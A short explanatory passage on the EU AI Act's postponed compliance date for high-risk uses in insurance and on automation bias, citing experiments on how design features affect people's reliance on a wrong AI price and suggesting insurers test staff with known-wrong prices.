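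Insurers do not have to comply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the requirements on high-risk uses of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

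Awareness of over-reliance is probably not enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. The apartment experiments support the concern about design, because with the same model and apartments, a visible formula or a short warning changed how closely people followed a wrong price. An insurer can test its own staff for over-reliance before the rules apply by giving them applications with prices it knows are wrong and counting how many they correct.
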